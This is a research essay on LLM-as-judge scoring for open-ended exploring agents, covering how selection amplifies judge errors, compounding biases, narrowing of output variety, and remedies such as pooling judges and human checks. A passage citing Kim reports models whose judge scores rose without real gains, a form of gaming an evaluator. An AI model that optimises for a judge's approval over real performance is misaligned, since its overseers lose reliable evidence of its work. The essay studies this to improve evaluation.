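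Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect judge, because the averages that judges have to match are noisier on divisive answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, if half the ratings are 1 and half are 5, their standard deviation is 2, and an average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.4. If nearly everyone agrees and the standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error is 0.1. Jiang and colleagues also found weaker agreement on answers of similar quality, where there is less real difference for a judge to detect.

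An agent still has to choose when people disagree about what is interesting. If its judge is little better than chance then, the agent will treat a nearly arbitrary verdict as a strong preference, because a single score doesn't show how much people disagree. This is an inference from the ratings, since the study didn't include an agent.

### What selection does to an error

Errors collect at the top of a judge's scores, where an agent makes its choices. Suppose an agent generates 100 candidates and pursues the one with the best score. Assume that the scores and people's true interest both follow bell curves and that they correlate at *r*. The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and each standard deviation of score is worth *r* standard deviations of interest. The winner's expected true interest is therefore

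2.5 × *r*

standard deviations above the mean. At 0.88, the best correlation on the human-written mathematics problems, this is 2.2. At 0.336, the best on the model-written ones, it is 0.84.

The more candidates an agent searches, the more the top score also overstates that candidate's true interest. The best of 10,000 candidates scores, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.336 between score and true interest, its expected true interest is 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the score overstates it by about 2.6, compared with 1.7 for the best of 100.

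Real results can be worse than this formula predicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) cites an experiment by Landesberg in which a judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with true quality. The formula implies that picking the judge's favourite would capture 47% of the possible gain, but it captured 21%. A correlation across many prompts rises when the judge can tell easy prompts from hard ones, but that ability doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Likewise, an agent's judge may separate keys from walls very well and still be poor at choosing among ten similar passages. In Landesberg's experiment, having the judge compare answers in pairs instead of scoring them raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%.

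### Why repeated selection is worse

An agent usually builds on what it has chosen, so a consistent bias in its judge adds up over many rounds, while random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with the length of a description, and length has nothing to do with interest. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates will be about 1.25 standard deviations longer than average. If the agent then writes 100 variations on the winner, with the same spread as before, the next winner will be longer by another 1.25. After four rounds, the description will be about 5 standard deviations longer than the original average. True interest would also rise in this simple model, but in practice a description can keep getting longer after the idea has stopped getting more interesting.

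Selection also makes the judge less informative. If an agent keeps only the top tenth of candidates by score, those candidates differ little in the qualities the judge detects. If the judge's scores and people's ratings are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.88 between them across all candidates falls to about 0.61 among those kept, and one of 0.69 falls to about 0.36. This may partly explain why models predicted people's ratings so poorly on problems that models had written to be interesting.

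The agent's earlier choices then shape its skills. In OMNI-EPIC, both the model that invents tasks and the judge work from an archive of earlier tasks. If early verdicts favour tasks with bridges, the agent gets better at crossing bridges, harder bridge tasks become learnable, and later judgments draw on an archive with more bridge tasks. The judge's errors could then be harder to notice, because the agent would be making real progress on the tasks it had been steered towards. This is an inference, since nobody has reported it happening in OMNI-EPIC.

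Kim ran a loop in which the results were easy to check. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned pictures of tables into web code, making eight attempts at each. After each attempt, the same model, acting as judge, scored the result from 0 to 100 and listed errors. On 476 financial tables, accuracy fell from 0.792 on the first attempt to 0.772 on the last. Accuracy fell just as much in a comparison run without the judge's comments, so the comments did not cause the decline. Keeping the attempt with the highest score still gave worse results than always keeping the first. On a second set of 272 tables, the attempts the judge scored highest achieved 20% to 28% of the possible improvement, compared with 10% for a random attempt.

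Kim also cites two experiments that come closer to showing amplification. When a model repeatedly revised essays and scored them itself, its scores moved away from people's. When another model was trained against a judge that had no correct answers to consult, the judge passed more of the model's work, but the model's accuracy stopped improving. In both experiments, the judge rated the agent's work more highly without the agent getting better at the task. The experiments concern writing and accuracy, so it is an inference that the same would happen with interest.

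### Narrowing

A judge that recognises the canon of mathematics, as Gangloff's did, will tend to steer an agent towards subjects that people already write about. The problem is worse if the candidates are also conventional. Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and most of the answers were that time is a river. They call this sameness across models an "Artificial Hivemind".

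Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, though the rest contained dozens of other comparisons, including pickpockets and glaciers. They object that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers as a baseline, and that their measure counted many pairs of answers with different ideas as similar. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

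*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) did compare models with people, and found that stories by people differed from one another more than stories by the ten models did. Telling the models what to avoid did little to increase the variety. The studies measured variety in different ways, so a prompt may change the wording or imagery of an answer more easily than the plot of a story. Neither study tested how models judge.

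The narrowing could reinforce itself over time. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), training on model-written text further reduces a model's variety, and people who use the models also start to write more alike. A judge trained on the resulting text would have a narrower record of human interest to learn from. Experiments support the separate effects, but the full loop is still a hypothesis.

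A model judge may also miss discoveries that people have no words for. If the static in the dungeon paused for a moment whenever the agent stood on a certain tile, a caption would still read "a screen of static", and a judge trained on a lot of text about static would rate it boring. A formula such as learning progress could detect the pattern, because the agent would slowly get better at predicting the pauses. A judge given images might detect it too, but only if the prompt included enough frames. This is again inference, and it is hard to test because researchers would first need a collection of interesting things that nobody had described.

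A judge can neglect minority interests even when it is right about people in general. Suppose 70% of players would rather look for the exit and 30% would rather collect every object. A judge that always picks the more popular option sends every agent to the exit. Testing a judge against the human consensus can hide this problem, because a judge that always matched the consensus would score perfectly but never represent anybody outside it. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), the judge agreed with the consensus on measures of variety slightly more often than individual people agreed with each other. Judges may also put text in less common languages at a disadvantage. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which they gave such text lower scores.

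### Remedies and their costs

The available remedies correct different errors, so one cannot simply replace another.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in both orders | Order bias | Length, style and self-preference | Twice as many calls |
| Pooling several judges | The quirks of one model | Errors that the models share | A set of calls for each judge |
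| Adding learning progress | Time spent on what the agent can't learn | Useful tasks that the judge calls boring | Attempts at each task |
| Personalised judges | The loss of individual tastes | Each person's own blind spots | Many verdicts from each person |
| Periodic human checks | Gradual drift away from people | Errors between checks | People's time |
| Some random choices | Neglect of whatever the judge dislikes | Errors in all the other choices | Attempts at dull things |

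Good evidence supports asking a model judge about each pair in both orders when it compares texts. When Soumik combined this method with step-by-step reasoning and a list of criteria, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Part of the gain may come from ties, because the method answers "tie" whenever the two orders disagree, and some of the human verdicts were ties. An agent can't act on a tie, so it would need another way to choose in those cases. In Awuni and colleagues' panel of older models, the verdict reversed for 55% of pairs when the order changed, so an agent using those judges would need another way to make more than half its choices.

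How much pooling helps depends on how alike the judges are. If each judge correlates with people at *r* and the judges correlate with one another at *c*, the average of *k* judges correlates with people at

*r* / √[(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*]

Averaging five judges that each have an *r* of 0.336 raises it to 0.51 if the judges correlate with one another at only 0.3. Gangloff's two judges correlated at 0.895, and averaging any number of judges that similar would reach at most 0.36. Jiang and colleagues give the same warning about groups of models that share training methods. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel from equal representation of model families to a different mix changed 18.5% of its verdicts. Pools of models did match the spread of human ratings of mathematics problems, but averaging their verdicts would lose that spread.

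Learning progress has been tested in an actual agent, where OMNI's combination of learning progress and the judge's labels did better than learning progress alone. Learning progress protects against the random static, however highly the judge rates it, but not against a judge that labels a good task boring. A gentler penalty than OMNI's, such as cutting the weight of a task labeled boring to a tenth, would let the agent recover from that mistake, but the agent would also spend more practice on tasks that really are dull.

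For personalised judges, the published gains are large but doubtful. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models to predict how particular experts would judge the creativity of stories. The predictions correlated with the experts' verdicts at 0.52 to 0.61, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5 given one example of the expert's judgments. The method scores how far an expert's written explanation changes the model's belief and uses that score to predict the verdict. An explanation usually reveals the verdict, however, and GPT-5 was not given it. An agent exploring somewhere new would not have these explanations either. The data also cover only 48 stories, and the researchers don't say whether they kept all the verdicts on each story in the same split, so the models may have trained on other verdicts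 about the test stories.

Human checks are the most direct remedy for drift, but they need many items. If people rate 50 items and the judge's correlation with their ratings is 0.34, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.56, which is too wide to detect a moderate decline. With 25 raters per item, as Jiang and colleagues had, even 50 items require 1,250 ratings. *DIAL* (2026) tries to reduce the number of human ratings needed by combining a limited number of human comparisons with verdicts from several judges, after correcting the verdicts for order. The checks also have to include items the judge rejected, since people who see only its top-rated items can't find the interesting ones it missed.

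Random choices supply such items, and they lower the average interest of an agent's picks least when the judge is weak. Suppose an agent makes one choice in ten at random and otherwise takes the candidate the judge rates highest out of 100. The average true interest of its picks falls from 2.2 to about 2.0 if the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true interest, but only from 0.84 to 0.76 if the correlation is 0.336. Random choices do more harm where most options lead nowhere. In Intelligent Go-Explore, returning to a random state every time cut success on the hardest grid tasks by almost half, though an agent that did so one time in ten would presumably lose much less.
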